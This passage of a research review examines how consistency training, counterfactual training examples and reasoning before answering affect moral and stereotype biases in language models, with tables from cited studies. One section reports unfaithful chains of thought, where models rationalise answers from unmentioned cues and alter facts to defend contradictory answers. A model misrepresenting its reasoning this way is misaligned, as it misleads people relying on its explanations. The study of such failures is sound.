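No moral reason supports 55 percent. The figure is too low if the deer's suffering is a strong reason to end its life, and too high if killing it would be wrong. The average also depends on how biased the model was before training. If the second rate had been 70 percent instead of 90, the average would have been 45 percent, and the model would recommend leaving the deer more often, even though the deer's condition was the same.

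The best argument for averaging is that if the default pulls the model equally hard in each version, its effects cancel out and the average shows which way the model would lean without it. Huang's stance formula relies on the same idea, and here it gives 0.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.1, or slightly in favour of euthanasia. This may be a fair estimate of the model's opinion, but it gives no reason to think the opinion is right.

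### Why the two answers must be opposite

Another problem is that most consistency training teaches a model to repeat its words, while the deer test checks whether it favours the same outcome. An exam answer should stay the same when a user's opinion is added to the question, which Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) call invariance in *Position*. Reversing the default in the deer case should instead switch the answer between "yes" and "no". This is equivariance, where the answer changes in a specified way. A model that learns to repeat the same word in both versions of the deer case therefore learns to favour opposite outcomes.

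The table shows what the invented model would do if each kind of training worked perfectly. The last column is the chance that it gives the same word in both versions, assuming its two answers are independent.

| Training target | Favours euthanasia when friend waits | Favours euthanasia when friend will act | Same word twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20% | 90% | 74% |
| Copy the words used when the friend waits | 20% | 80% | 68% |
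| Copy the words used when the friend will act | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| Copy the outcome favoured when the friend waits | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Copy the outcome favoured when the friend will act | 90% | 90% | 18% |
| Average the outcomes | 55% | 55% | about 50% |

Training the model to copy its words from one version to the other narrows the gap between them only slightly, and may widen it. The gap is 70 percentage points before training. It shrinks to 60 if the model copies from the waiting version, but grows to 80 if it copies from the other. A developer who compared only how often the model says "yes" to each version would see identical rates and wrongly conclude that the training had worked. Activation training would probably fail in a similar way, because similar activations just before the answer tend to produce the same word.

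The problem is worse if the model also copies its reasoning. Suppose that when the friend is waiting, the model argues that people should not interfere with wildlife and answers "no". If it learns to give the same response when the friend is about to act, it will argue against interfering and then let the friend kill the deer.

The last row of the table shows that equal rates do not make a model consistent either. After averaging, the default no longer has a systematic effect, but the model's answers are no more consistent than coin tosses. On Lee's measures, its omission bias rate would fall from 72 to about 25 percent, while its action bias rate would rise from 2 to about 25 percent.

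A developer could deal with this by rewarding the model whenever its two answers differ. Pres and colleagues similarly recommend scoring related answers together instead of one at a time, but they warn that a model may become consistent in a trivial way. In the deer case, it could say "yes" whenever it is asked about having something done and "no" whenever it is asked about stopping it. It would then favour the proposed act in every dilemma, however terrible the act, and still have a perfect frame-consistent rate. Pres and colleagues therefore advise combining consistency with another training goal, such as staying close to an existing model. With omission bias, however, the obvious model to use is the one that has the bias, so staying close to it could preserve the bias.

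### Making a clean prompt

Some moral biases do have clean prompts. A developer can delete a remark such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" from a story and apply any of the four methods directly. For the disease problem, the developer could write a prompt that states both how many people will live and how many will die. Neither order of the options is clean, but averaging over the orders seems less arbitrary, because no one thinks either order is morally special.

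For the deer, the developer could leave out the default and ask whether it is better for the friend to euthanize the deer or leave it alone. If the model chose euthanasia 70 percent of the time (another invented figure), the targets would be 70 percent "yes" when the friend waits and 30 percent "yes" when the friend is about to act. The order of the two outcomes could still affect the answer, so the developer would need to ask the question in both orders. Someone who thinks that acting differs morally from allowing would also object that the new question leaves out something important. The approach is safest for dilemmas where people agree that the default doesn't matter.

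On-policy training offers another possibility, because the teacher's prompt can include information that the student's doesn't. In one of Han's experiments, the teacher's prompt stated a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The student's prompt contained only a request for a toddler's snack, and the student learned to warn of the danger without the reminder. For the deer, the teacher's prompt could contain the student's version, a description of the reversed default, and an instruction to favour the same outcome in both versions. Nobody would have to translate the teacher's "yes" or "no", because it would be answering the same version as the student. The developer would first have to check that the longer prompt makes the teacher frame-consistent, since Han and colleagues warn that their method works only if the teacher's prompt reliably produces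 the desired behaviour.

All of these methods also assume that the model's answers to the clean prompts are good enough to copy. Irpan and colleagues point out that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe. When they trained models to refuse dangerous requests, they used only cases where the model had already refused the plain version. A developer could filter moral dilemmas the same way, but someone would have to judge which of the model's answers are acceptable. Anyone willing to make that judgment could also write the right answers into the training examples.

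## What can counterfactual training examples do?

Counterfactual data augmentation adds altered copies of examples to a model's training data. A developer takes an example with a known right answer (its label), changes one feature, and decides whether the label should stay the same. Unlike in consistency training, a person or a rule supplies the label, so a developer can teach a model that a feature matters in one case and not in another. But the model also learns the labeller's moral opinions.

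Writing *x* for the text of an example and *y* for its label, the altered copy takes one of two forms:

- label kept: (*x*, *y*) → (*x*′, *y*)
- label changed: (*x*, *y*) → (*x*′, *y*′)

The developer then trains the model on the originals and the copies together. Suppose 80 of 100 sentences about doctors use "he" and 20 use "she". Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped gives 100 of each, so the word "doctor" no longer makes "he" more likely.

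### From swapped pronouns to edited reviews

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, used the method against gender stereotypes in systems that work out which words refer to the same person. In sentences like "The doctor ran because he is late", the systems linked some occupations more strongly to "he" and others to "she". Lu and colleagues swapped the gendered words in the training texts and kept the labels. The average gap across occupations fell by 66 percent in one system and 68 percent in another, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

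They also combined the swaps with a method that removes gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. In one system, the combination overcorrected when they applied the method both before and after training, and a bias of 2.74 in favour of men became one of 2.89 in favour of women.

Swapping single words works badly in languages where other words have to agree with the noun. In Spanish, *el ingeniero experto* (the skilled engineer) becomes *la ingeniera experta* when the engineer is a woman, so all three words change. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that changes the noun, infers which other words must agree with it, and rewrites them. Across four languages, training on the rewritten sentences reduced gender stereotyping by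 an average factor of 2.5.

In these experiments the label always stayed the same. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead paid people to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the label, for example by changing the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. Simple models trained on the original reviews had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. The editors left such words in place, so the words no longer predicted the label in the combined set of original and edited reviews.

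The table shows how often a small neural network and BERT, a larger pretrained model, classified reviews correctly.

| Training reviews | Small network, original reviews | Small network, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
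| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The small network trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on the edited ones. BERT did much better, so today's models, which have had far more pretraining, may benefit less from training on edited reviews. The edits did improve BERT's accuracy on reviews from another source, Amazon product reviews, where it scored 85.1 percent after training on a mix of original and edited reviews and 80.0 percent after training on the same number of original reviews.

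*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) covers a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. It reports that edited examples helped no more than a similar number of ordinary ones and could make models less robust on deliberately difficult examples.

### Teaching a model which differences matter

A fair model cannot ignore every difference between people. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests and found that 32 treat ignoring group differences as the ideal. They wrote new questions whose answers depend on the group, such as whom a synagogue may favour when it hires a director. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at such questions. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented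 in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to treat groups differently where they should not.

A general instruction seems to push a model in the same direction everywhere. Labelled examples could in principle teach it to tell the cases apart, and Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, came close to testing this. They made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. A language model then sorted the pairs under a policy that the researchers had developed with experts:

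- 1,737 pairs where the difference should not matter, such as requests for cooking instructions
- 379 pairs where it should, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers
- 466 pairs where either approach is acceptable, such as requests for advice before a blind date

These labels describe the pair but don't specify the right answer, so the method is somewhere between consistency training and counterfactual data augmentation.

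Demir and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using a separate reward model, whose scores determine which responses become more likely. The reward model was biased and, on average, gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person. To correct for this in pairs of prompts where gender should not matter, the researchers changed "he" to "she" in the response to the man's prompt, then scored both responses as answers to the woman's prompt. They did the same in the other direction, and training reduced any remaining gap between the scores. For pairs where the difference should matter, they used the ordinary scores.

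Three AI judges rated the resulting model against one with ordinary reward training. In their ratings, it treated people more equally where the differences between them should not matter. Where those differences should matter, its answers stayed about as good as before, while the other model's got worse. But the judges' individual ratings agreed only modestly beyond chance. In yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals, the gap between groups grew as much as it did under ordinary training. The model also got fewer multiple-choice questions right when the correct answer was to distinguish between groups.

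Knowing that a difference is relevant does not determine how it should affect the answer. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs have no single target, so they fell back on the ordinary scores. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem without training any model. They had models decide whether group membership was relevant before answering. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, this gave the best results on questions that call for different treatment. But correcting the models' mistakes about relevance sometimes failed to improve the final answers, or even made them worse.

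Developers can also use counterfactual examples to correct the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers took responses that people had rejected, added a fault such as jargon or vagueness, and still labelled the response that people had preferred as better. Fine-tuning on these examples reduced the reward models' bias towards all five features tested. If chatbots acquire omission bias because raters prefer cautious answers, a developer might use similar examples to correct the reward model before using it to train the chatbot.

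### A training set for one dilemma

An invented case can show what a moral training set would need. Elena, who is Spanish, runs a charity's van service. On Saturday the van can take either five patients from one village or three from another to routine hospital check-ups. Software has picked the group of three at random, and Elena has not told anyone yet. Should she change the schedule?

| Change to the story | Label | Who gets the van |
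|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | The five |
| Elena is Korean | Yes | The five |
| The software has picked the five | No | The five |
| Elena has promised the van to the three, who then turned down other lifts | No | The three |
| Elena has made that promise, and the software has picked the five | Yes | The three |
| Elena has promised to wash the van afterwards | Yes | The five |
| The group of three is now a group of eight | No | The eight |

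Suppose the developer included only the original and copies with other nationalities. Every label would be "yes". A model could fit these examples by ignoring nationality, which is the intended lesson. It could fit them just as well by always answering "yes", or by ignoring any small change to a familiar story. Such a model would still answer "yes" and send the van to the three when the software picked the five, and it would also disregard Elena's promise.

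Adding the reversed default rules out a model that always says "yes", but not one that always sends the van to the larger group. Adding Elena's promise to the smaller group of three rules out the second model. Her promise to wash the van is there because a model might otherwise learn to favour the smaller group whenever the word "promise" appears, whatever she has promised.

The last row guards against a problem that *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) identified. If only edits to the promise changed who gets the van, the number of patients would stay the same every time the outcome changed, and the model might learn to ignore that number. The paper gives an example from the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If editors always reverse the label by changing the verb, say from "eating" to "drinking", a model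 can learn to rely only on verbs and miss a change from two children to three.

Joshi and He confirmed the problem by training models on one type of edit and testing them on others. Models trained on pairs where editors had inserted words scored 79.3 percent on new pairs of that type, compared with 74.9 percent for models trained on ordinary data. On pairs where editors had added or removed a negation, the models trained on insertions scored only 55.0 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for those trained on ordinary data. Joshi and He also found that, in a simplified mathematical model where the relevant and irrelevant features are equally strong overall, augmentation does more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77 percent of the relevant information. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for moral dilemmas, but dilemmas usually have many relevant features, and a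 developer is unlikely to think of them all.

### Whose labels?

The labels for the promise are the most open to dispute. Someone who thinks two extra check-ups outweigh a broken promise would label that row "yes", and their training set would be just as consistent. Two labellers who disagree about the injured deer could also produce two frame-consistent models that give opposite advice.

Methods that edit particular moral judgments in a model can replace sensible judgments as well as correct bad ones, because the label supplied for an edit can be arbitrary. In one example from *CounterMoral* (2026), a set of tests for these methods, the edit changes the judgment attached to confessing to a mistake from "accountability" to "self-incrimination".

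Consistency training has a similar problem, because the model's existing opinions also came from earlier training. But people can at least inspect labels. A company could publish its labelled dilemmas, and critics could identify the labels they reject. The company could also leave out cases like the promise to the three, or label only the pair, as Demir and colleagues did. A pair label works for nationality, which the model should simply ignore, but it can't teach the model how much a promise should count.

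### Unnatural edits and linked features

Automatic edits can produce nonsense. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example of a text that introduces Elizabeth and then refers to her as "he" and "king", and *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) cites a man who has hot flashes because of menopause. Even careful human edits leave traces that a model can detect. In the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model could therefore learn to treat edited stories differently and keep judging ordinary ones as before.

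In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model make larger and more natural changes. In some settings, models trained on these rewritten texts classified reviews better than models trained on people's minimal edits. With moral dilemmas, freer rewriting may also change something else that matters in the story, and the label may then be wrong.

Some features are hard to change alone because they occur together in the world. Elena's nationality is irrelevant to who should get the van, but nationality can matter when a landlord is deciding whether to report a lodger who has no residence permit. Changing the lodger from Afghan to Swiss also changes how dangerous deportation would be. A rule that keeps the label the same whenever nationality changes would teach the model to ignore that danger. Under the policy used by Demir and colleagues, a difference counts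 as relevant if it affects a risk assessment, so someone has to examine each story.

A bias can also return through features linked to the one that was changed. The word-swapping rules in the same experiment do not change names, so a response can still reveal a person's gender. Similarly, a developer who replaced "Spanish" with "Korean" but left "Elena" in every copy would not have tested whether the model responds to the name.

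### Associations that survive debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of a bias can remain after it seems to have gone. They examined two methods for removing gender from word embeddings, neither of which used counterfactual examples. Both methods made words such as "nurse" about equally close to "he" and "she", but "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", other words with a feminine stereotype. When a program sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups, the groups matched the original stereotypes with 92.5 percent accuracy for one method and 85.6 percent for the other, compared with 99.9 and 100 percent before debiasing.

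Word embeddings are much simpler than today's chatbots, but some later results on chatbots are similar. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained version of Llama 3 70B with the chatbot version. When they asked directly whether black goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, the pretrained model gave biased answers 49.6 percent of the time and the chatbot 8.1 percent. They also tested the association indirectly by having the models pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would give the stereotyped pairing 50 percent of the time. The pretrained model gave it 64.1 percent of the time and the chatbot 91.4 percent.

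Sun and colleagues think the chatbot interprets "black" and "white" as colours in the indirect test, so its training against racism has no effect there. In a smaller Llama model, they replaced the activations for the two words with activations from a text that was clearly about race, and the stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. This supports their explanation, but if it is right, some of the pairings may reflect the use of black as a symbol of evil rather than racial bias. When the test used names typical of black and white Americans instead, the chatbot made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5 percent of the time.

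Both experiments give a reason to test whether counterfactual examples hide biases in this way, though neither shows that they do. A developer who trains a model on stories that state Elena's nationality should also test the model on stories that only imply her nationality, through a name, a home town or a native language.

### The evidence on moral judgments

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on counterfactual versions of moral dilemmas and then measured its moral biases, but suitable training material exists. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) describes 550 sentences, each in 27 versions that differ only in gender and pronoun. These differences alone changed the moral judgments of models from six families. A developer could remove any sentences where gender makes a moral difference, give all 27 versions of each remaining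 sentence the same label, and train a model on them.

For biases of this kind, the results on stereotypes are encouraging, because the edit is again a swap of a few words. Omission bias is harder to train out. Its training examples have to reverse the default and invert the answer, which is closer to what the review editors did. Hardly anyone disputes the labels those editors worked with. Kaushik and colleagues rejected only about 2 percent of the edited reviews, mostly because the verdict had not really changed or the text was spam. People would dispute far more of the labels in a set of moral dilemmas.

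An experiment need not be expensive, since Kaushik and colleagues spent less than $11,000 on creating and checking their edited examples. Two groups of people with opposing moral views could label the same dilemmas under both defaults, and researchers could train one model on each group's labels. They could train a third model on the same number of ordinary dilemmas to measure how much of any improvement came from extra training. If omission bias on new dilemmas fell equally in the first two models and much less in the third, researchers could credit the reversed pairs, regardless of which group was right about the deer.

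## Does reasoning before answering reduce moral bias or strengthen it?

To make a model reason before it answers, a developer adds an instruction to the prompt or turns on a setting, and the model writes a chain of thought before giving its verdict. Unlike consistency training and counterfactual examples, this doesn't change the model's weights or require anyone to supply a target response or a label.

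The hope that reasoning before answering will reduce bias comes from dual-process psychology, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. On this theory, biases such as framing and anchoring come from fast thinking, and people can notice and correct them by thinking slowly. If a chain of thought works like slow thinking in people, models should become less biased the more they reason.

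*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) supports the comparison, using short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Writing out their reasoning helped ChatGPT models avoid the traps, although they still solved most of the puzzles when told to answer as briefly as possible. But anyone can check the answer to such a puzzle with a little arithmetic, which is rarely possible with a moral dilemma. When experimenters told philosophers to reflect on moral cases, the philosophers' judgments still shifted with the order and wording of the cases.

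### Early results

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested models on questions that invite a stereotype. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. The paper compared three prompts: the question alone, the question with a request for an unbiased answer, and the question with both that request and reasoning about how to avoid bias. In the largest model, the third prompt lowered the bias score by 84 percent compared with the first. The request alone also lowered it, so reasoning accounts for only part of the reduction.

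The same treatment overcorrected in another test, which asked the model about admitting a student to a law school course. The model favoured white students over otherwise identical Black students by 3 percentage points without the request and the reasoning, but favoured Black students by 7 points with them.

Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, found that reasoning could make models more biased. They told several versions of GPT-3 to think step by step, without asking them to avoid bias. In one example, the question was whether a Mormon man or a Hindu man had more than one wife. When the model answered directly, it gave the correct answer, that there was not enough information. When it reasoned first, it chose the Mormon man on the grounds that Mormonism allows polygamy. Across the stereotype tests, reasoning made biased answers 8.8 percentage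 points more common on average.

Reasoning also made the three models 19.4 points more likely, on average, to encourage harmful behaviour, but almost all of that increase came from one model. The share of its responses that discouraged the harm fell from 78 to 25 percent, while the other two models changed by less than 4 points.

Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the two teams got different results mainly because they used different prompts. A model told to reason about avoiding stereotypes has a goal for its reasoning, while a model told only to think step by step may look for evidence that picks out one of the two men. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) casts doubt even on the first approach, reporting that models are not morally sensitive and cannot use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves.

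*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on six kinds of task where deliberation makes people do worse. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) names three where chain-of-thought reasoning also hurts models: recognising faces, learning categories that have exceptions, and judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden set of rules. None of these tasks involved moral judgment, but if some moral judgments depend on recognising patterns that are hard to put into words, reasoning might hurt those too.

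A chain of thought can also misrepresent why a model gave its answer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, cites a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues as showing that models can rationalise answers that came from a cue their explanation never mentions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes similar behaviour when models answer a comparison question and its reverse, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is X smaller than Y?" Some models gave contradictory answers and defended them by altering the facts or switching arguments. The typical model switched arguments in 45 percent of the pairs where its reasoning was unfaithful.

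### Four prompts against omission bias

Lee and colleagues tested whether reasoning reduces omission bias on OMIT's 218 pairs of dilemmas. In the baseline, the eight main models could answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers compared this with four other prompts:

1. **Step by step.** The model thinks step by step and then answers.
2. **Principle first.** The model states its general moral position in one sentence, without using "yes", "no" or the action named in the question. It then applies this principle to the question.
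3. **Argue the opposite.** The model gives a tentative answer, writes one sentence making the strongest case against it, and answers again.
4. **Imagine the reverse.** The model gives a tentative answer, considers the same situation with the default reversed, and then answers the original question again.

The table shows the average results for the eight models.

| Prompt | Omission bias rate | Action bias rate | Frame-consistent rate |
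|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Argue the opposite | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the reverse | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step cut omission bias by more than half. But action bias and the frame-consistent rate each rose by 8 points, so half of the apparent improvement was a shift from one bias to the other. The same is true of stating a principle first. The other two prompts made the models less consistent, and with the last one they did worse than chance.

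Results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Each cell below gives the omission bias rate followed by the frame-consistent rate, in percent. The remaining percentage is the action bias rate.

| Model | At once | Step by step | Principle first | Argue the opposite | Imagine the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 / 44.0 | 9.6 / 67.0 | 33.0 / 62.8 | 81.2 / 18.8 | 73.9 / 25.2 |
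| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 / 65.6 | 3.7 / 72.9 | 5.5 / 76.6 | 39.4 / 59.2 | 55.0 / 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 / 45.9 | 38.1 / 54.1 | 89.6 / 10.4 | 43.3 / 40.5 | 96.3 / 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 / 84.4 | 8.7 / 74.8 | 1.4 / 79.2 | 14.7 / 78.4 | 35.8 / 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 / 64.2 | 13.0 / 75.8 | 6.0 / 78.0 | 64.7 / 35.3 | 45.9 / 50.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 / 82.1 | 7.4 / 84.8 | 2.3 / 89.4 | 24.8 / 74.8 | 19.7 / 77.5 |
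| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 / 52.8 | 27.1 / 66.4 | 19.7 / 74.8 | 39.4 / 58.3 | 58.7 / 39.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 / 71.0 | 4.4 / 77.9 | 8.3 / 74.3 | 15.8 / 69.4 | 68.3 / 30.7 |

Stating a principle first looks worse on average than thinking step by step mainly because of Llama 3.1 8B, whose omission bias rose to almost 90 percent with the principle-first prompt. Without this model, the average frame-consistent rate would be 76 percent for principle first and 74 percent for step by step. In Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, both prompts lowered omission bias but raised action bias so much that the model was less consistent than when it answered immediately.

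Lee and colleagues also tracked the pairs that had shown omission bias at baseline. Of the 517 pairs they could follow, step-by-step reasoning made 270 consistent, left 174 unchanged and turned 73 into action bias. The 270 newly consistent pairs alone would have raised the average frame-consistent rate by about 15 points. It rose by only 8, so reasoning must also have made well over 100 consistent pairs inconsistent.

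The poor result for imagining the reverse is surprising, because people can test themselves for omission bias in a similar way. The prompt's wording may partly explain it, since it told the model to judge the reversed situation without carrying over its first conclusion and never asked it to favour the same outcome in both. The result therefore doesn't show that a model would fail if told to compare its two answers and resolve any conflict.

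Some of these shifts may also reflect a changed preference for the word "no", since OMIT's omission bias rate can include yes–no bias.

### Turning thinking mode on

Many recent models have a thinking mode that makes them reason before they answer. Unlike the models in most of the experiments above, they were trained to reason this way. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared the instant and thinking modes of five models on 100 moral scenarios, asking each question three times per mode.

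Thirty of the scenarios came in groups of three that differed only in a personal detail such as race, religion or age. A model counted as inconsistent on a group if its verdict changed with the detail. Another twenty formed ten pairs, each with the same story in different words.

| Model | Inconsistent groups, instant | Inconsistent groups, thinking | Same verdict on reworded pairs, instant | Same verdict on reworded pairs, thinking | Verdicts changed by thinking |
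|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9% |

Madur concludes that reasoning substantially reduces demographic inconsistency, but the largest improvement, DeepSeek's fall from 0.30 to 0.10, reflects a change in two groups of scenarios. Two models declined slightly on reworded pairs, by one pair each. A model's three answers to the same question in the same mode differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so chance could explain some of the changed verdicts. The groups also varied criminal history and occupation, which may sometimes be morally relevant.

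In instant mode, the five models disagreed on 21 scenarios. Thinking brought their verdicts on these somewhat closer together, raising the average number of model pairs that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Madur notes, however, that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Thinking also created disagreement on four scenarios where the models had been unanimous. It changed the moral theory that a model said it was applying in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios, more often than it changed the verdict.

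The models also differed widely in how much they reasoned. Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or fragments of words) to reason about each question, and Qwen used 2,639. Claude may have changed so little because it hardly reasoned.

The evidence on stereotypes is stronger. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models indirectly by having them pair words, such as matching "Ben" or "Julia" with words about careers and families. A score of 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. Across fifteen stereotypes, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but those are different models. Reasoning made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

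Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often precedes words like "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations. If it simply replaced quick associations with careful thought, it should have weakened both kinds. Perhaps reasoning instead gives a model time to recognise a stereotype that its developers have trained it to avoid. That would fit the results for individual topics. Reasoning had the largest effect on associations between race and guilt, which people widely recognise as prejudice, and the smallest on words for skin tone such as "dark" and "light", which have many other meanings. Few developers are likely to have trained their models to recognise omission bias.

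Agreement with people is a separate question from consistency. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 versions of the trolley problem, some of them absurd. The reasoning models were more decisive and gave better-structured justifications. However, they did not always agree more with the millions of people who had voted on the same cases online, though those votes are a poor guide to what is right.

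### Does longer thinking help?

If deliberation corrects bias, more of it should correct more. Kraishan tested this on six biases in business decisions, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. None of the scenarios was a moral dilemma. Seven models from four companies answered 30 scenarios, with and without the bias trigger, in 12,350 calls. The reasoning models had limits of up to 8,192 tokens for their thinking. The bias score for each scenario was:

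- score = *k* × (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) ÷ (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of options on the answer scale, and *k* is 1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score mean a shift in the direction that people show. A score of −0.3 is therefore as large a bias as 0.3, but in the opposite direction.

Kraishan found that biases did not reliably shrink as models thought for longer. Reasoning models were also no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Their scores were on average 0.03 further from zero, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

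The results provide little evidence about much longer reasoning, because raising the token limit often didn't make the models think for longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that did, and its average rose only to 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever the limit, and the other two reasoning models often exceeded the lowest limit.

Anchoring was the only bias that reliably went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.16. Instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five scenarios that tested it. The average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the bias, and with five scenarios it narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). In one model, anchoring increased. Still, this one-line instruction reduced anchoring slightly more than additional thinking did.

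*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar failure in how models judge sources of information. With thinking turned on or off, meaningless but precise-looking numbers influenced four models about as much as a plausible research method did.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight non-moral biases and concluded that reasoning models resisted framing better, with no comparable gain on the other biases. Its published scores, which give the share of answers that did not show the bias, allow a comparison between ordinary models and models of the same family and size that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

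| Model family and size | Framing, ordinary | Framing, reasoning | Other seven biases, ordinary | Other seven biases, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 35.8% | 68.6% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 36.5% | 82.6% | 70.6% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 60.2% | 86.5% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| Llama 8B | 41.5% | 70.5% | 64.1% | 62.2% |
| Llama 70B | 69.7% | 71.7% | 74.6% | 74.2% |

One of their framing questions suggests why. A patient must choose between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. The first has the higher success rate, 89 percent, but the second sounds better. Reasoning helps here because the model can subtract 11 from 100 and compare the two rates. In the deer case, no calculation shows that a preference for inaction is a mistake.

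Part of the improvement may also come from how Knipper and colleagues measured bias. They counted only answers in the direction of the human bias, so a model that overreacted in the other direction would appear resistant. Kraishan found this kind of overreaction with framing, where all seven models shifted the opposite way from people.

### Which biases moved

The effect of reasoning depends on the bias and on how the model is asked to reason.

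| Bias | Type of reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | Step by step, or principle first | Fell on average, but rose sharply in one model with principle first |
| Omission bias | Second thoughts after a first answer | Rose on average |
| Action bias | Step by step, or principle first | Rose on average |
| Stereotyped answers | Reasoning about how to avoid bias | Fell, with overcorrection in one test |
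| Stereotyped answers | Step by step without a request to avoid bias | Rose on average in GPT-3 models |
| Stereotyped word pairings | Built-in or step-by-step reasoning | Fell in two of four model families |
| Verdicts that vary with personal details | Thinking mode | Fell slightly in three of five models |
| Verdicts that vary with rewording | Thinking mode | Hardly changed |
| Framing in non-moral decisions | Reasoning models | Fell in one comparison, no reliable change in another |
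| Anchoring | Longer thinking | No reliable change |
| Anchoring | Restating the numbers first | Fell slightly |

The table leaves out order effects, although they are among the best-documented moral biases in people. It also has no separate entry for yes–no bias, but reasoning evidently does not remove every bias of this kind, since Huang found at least one such bias at every level of reasoning.

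### Reasoning before and after commitment

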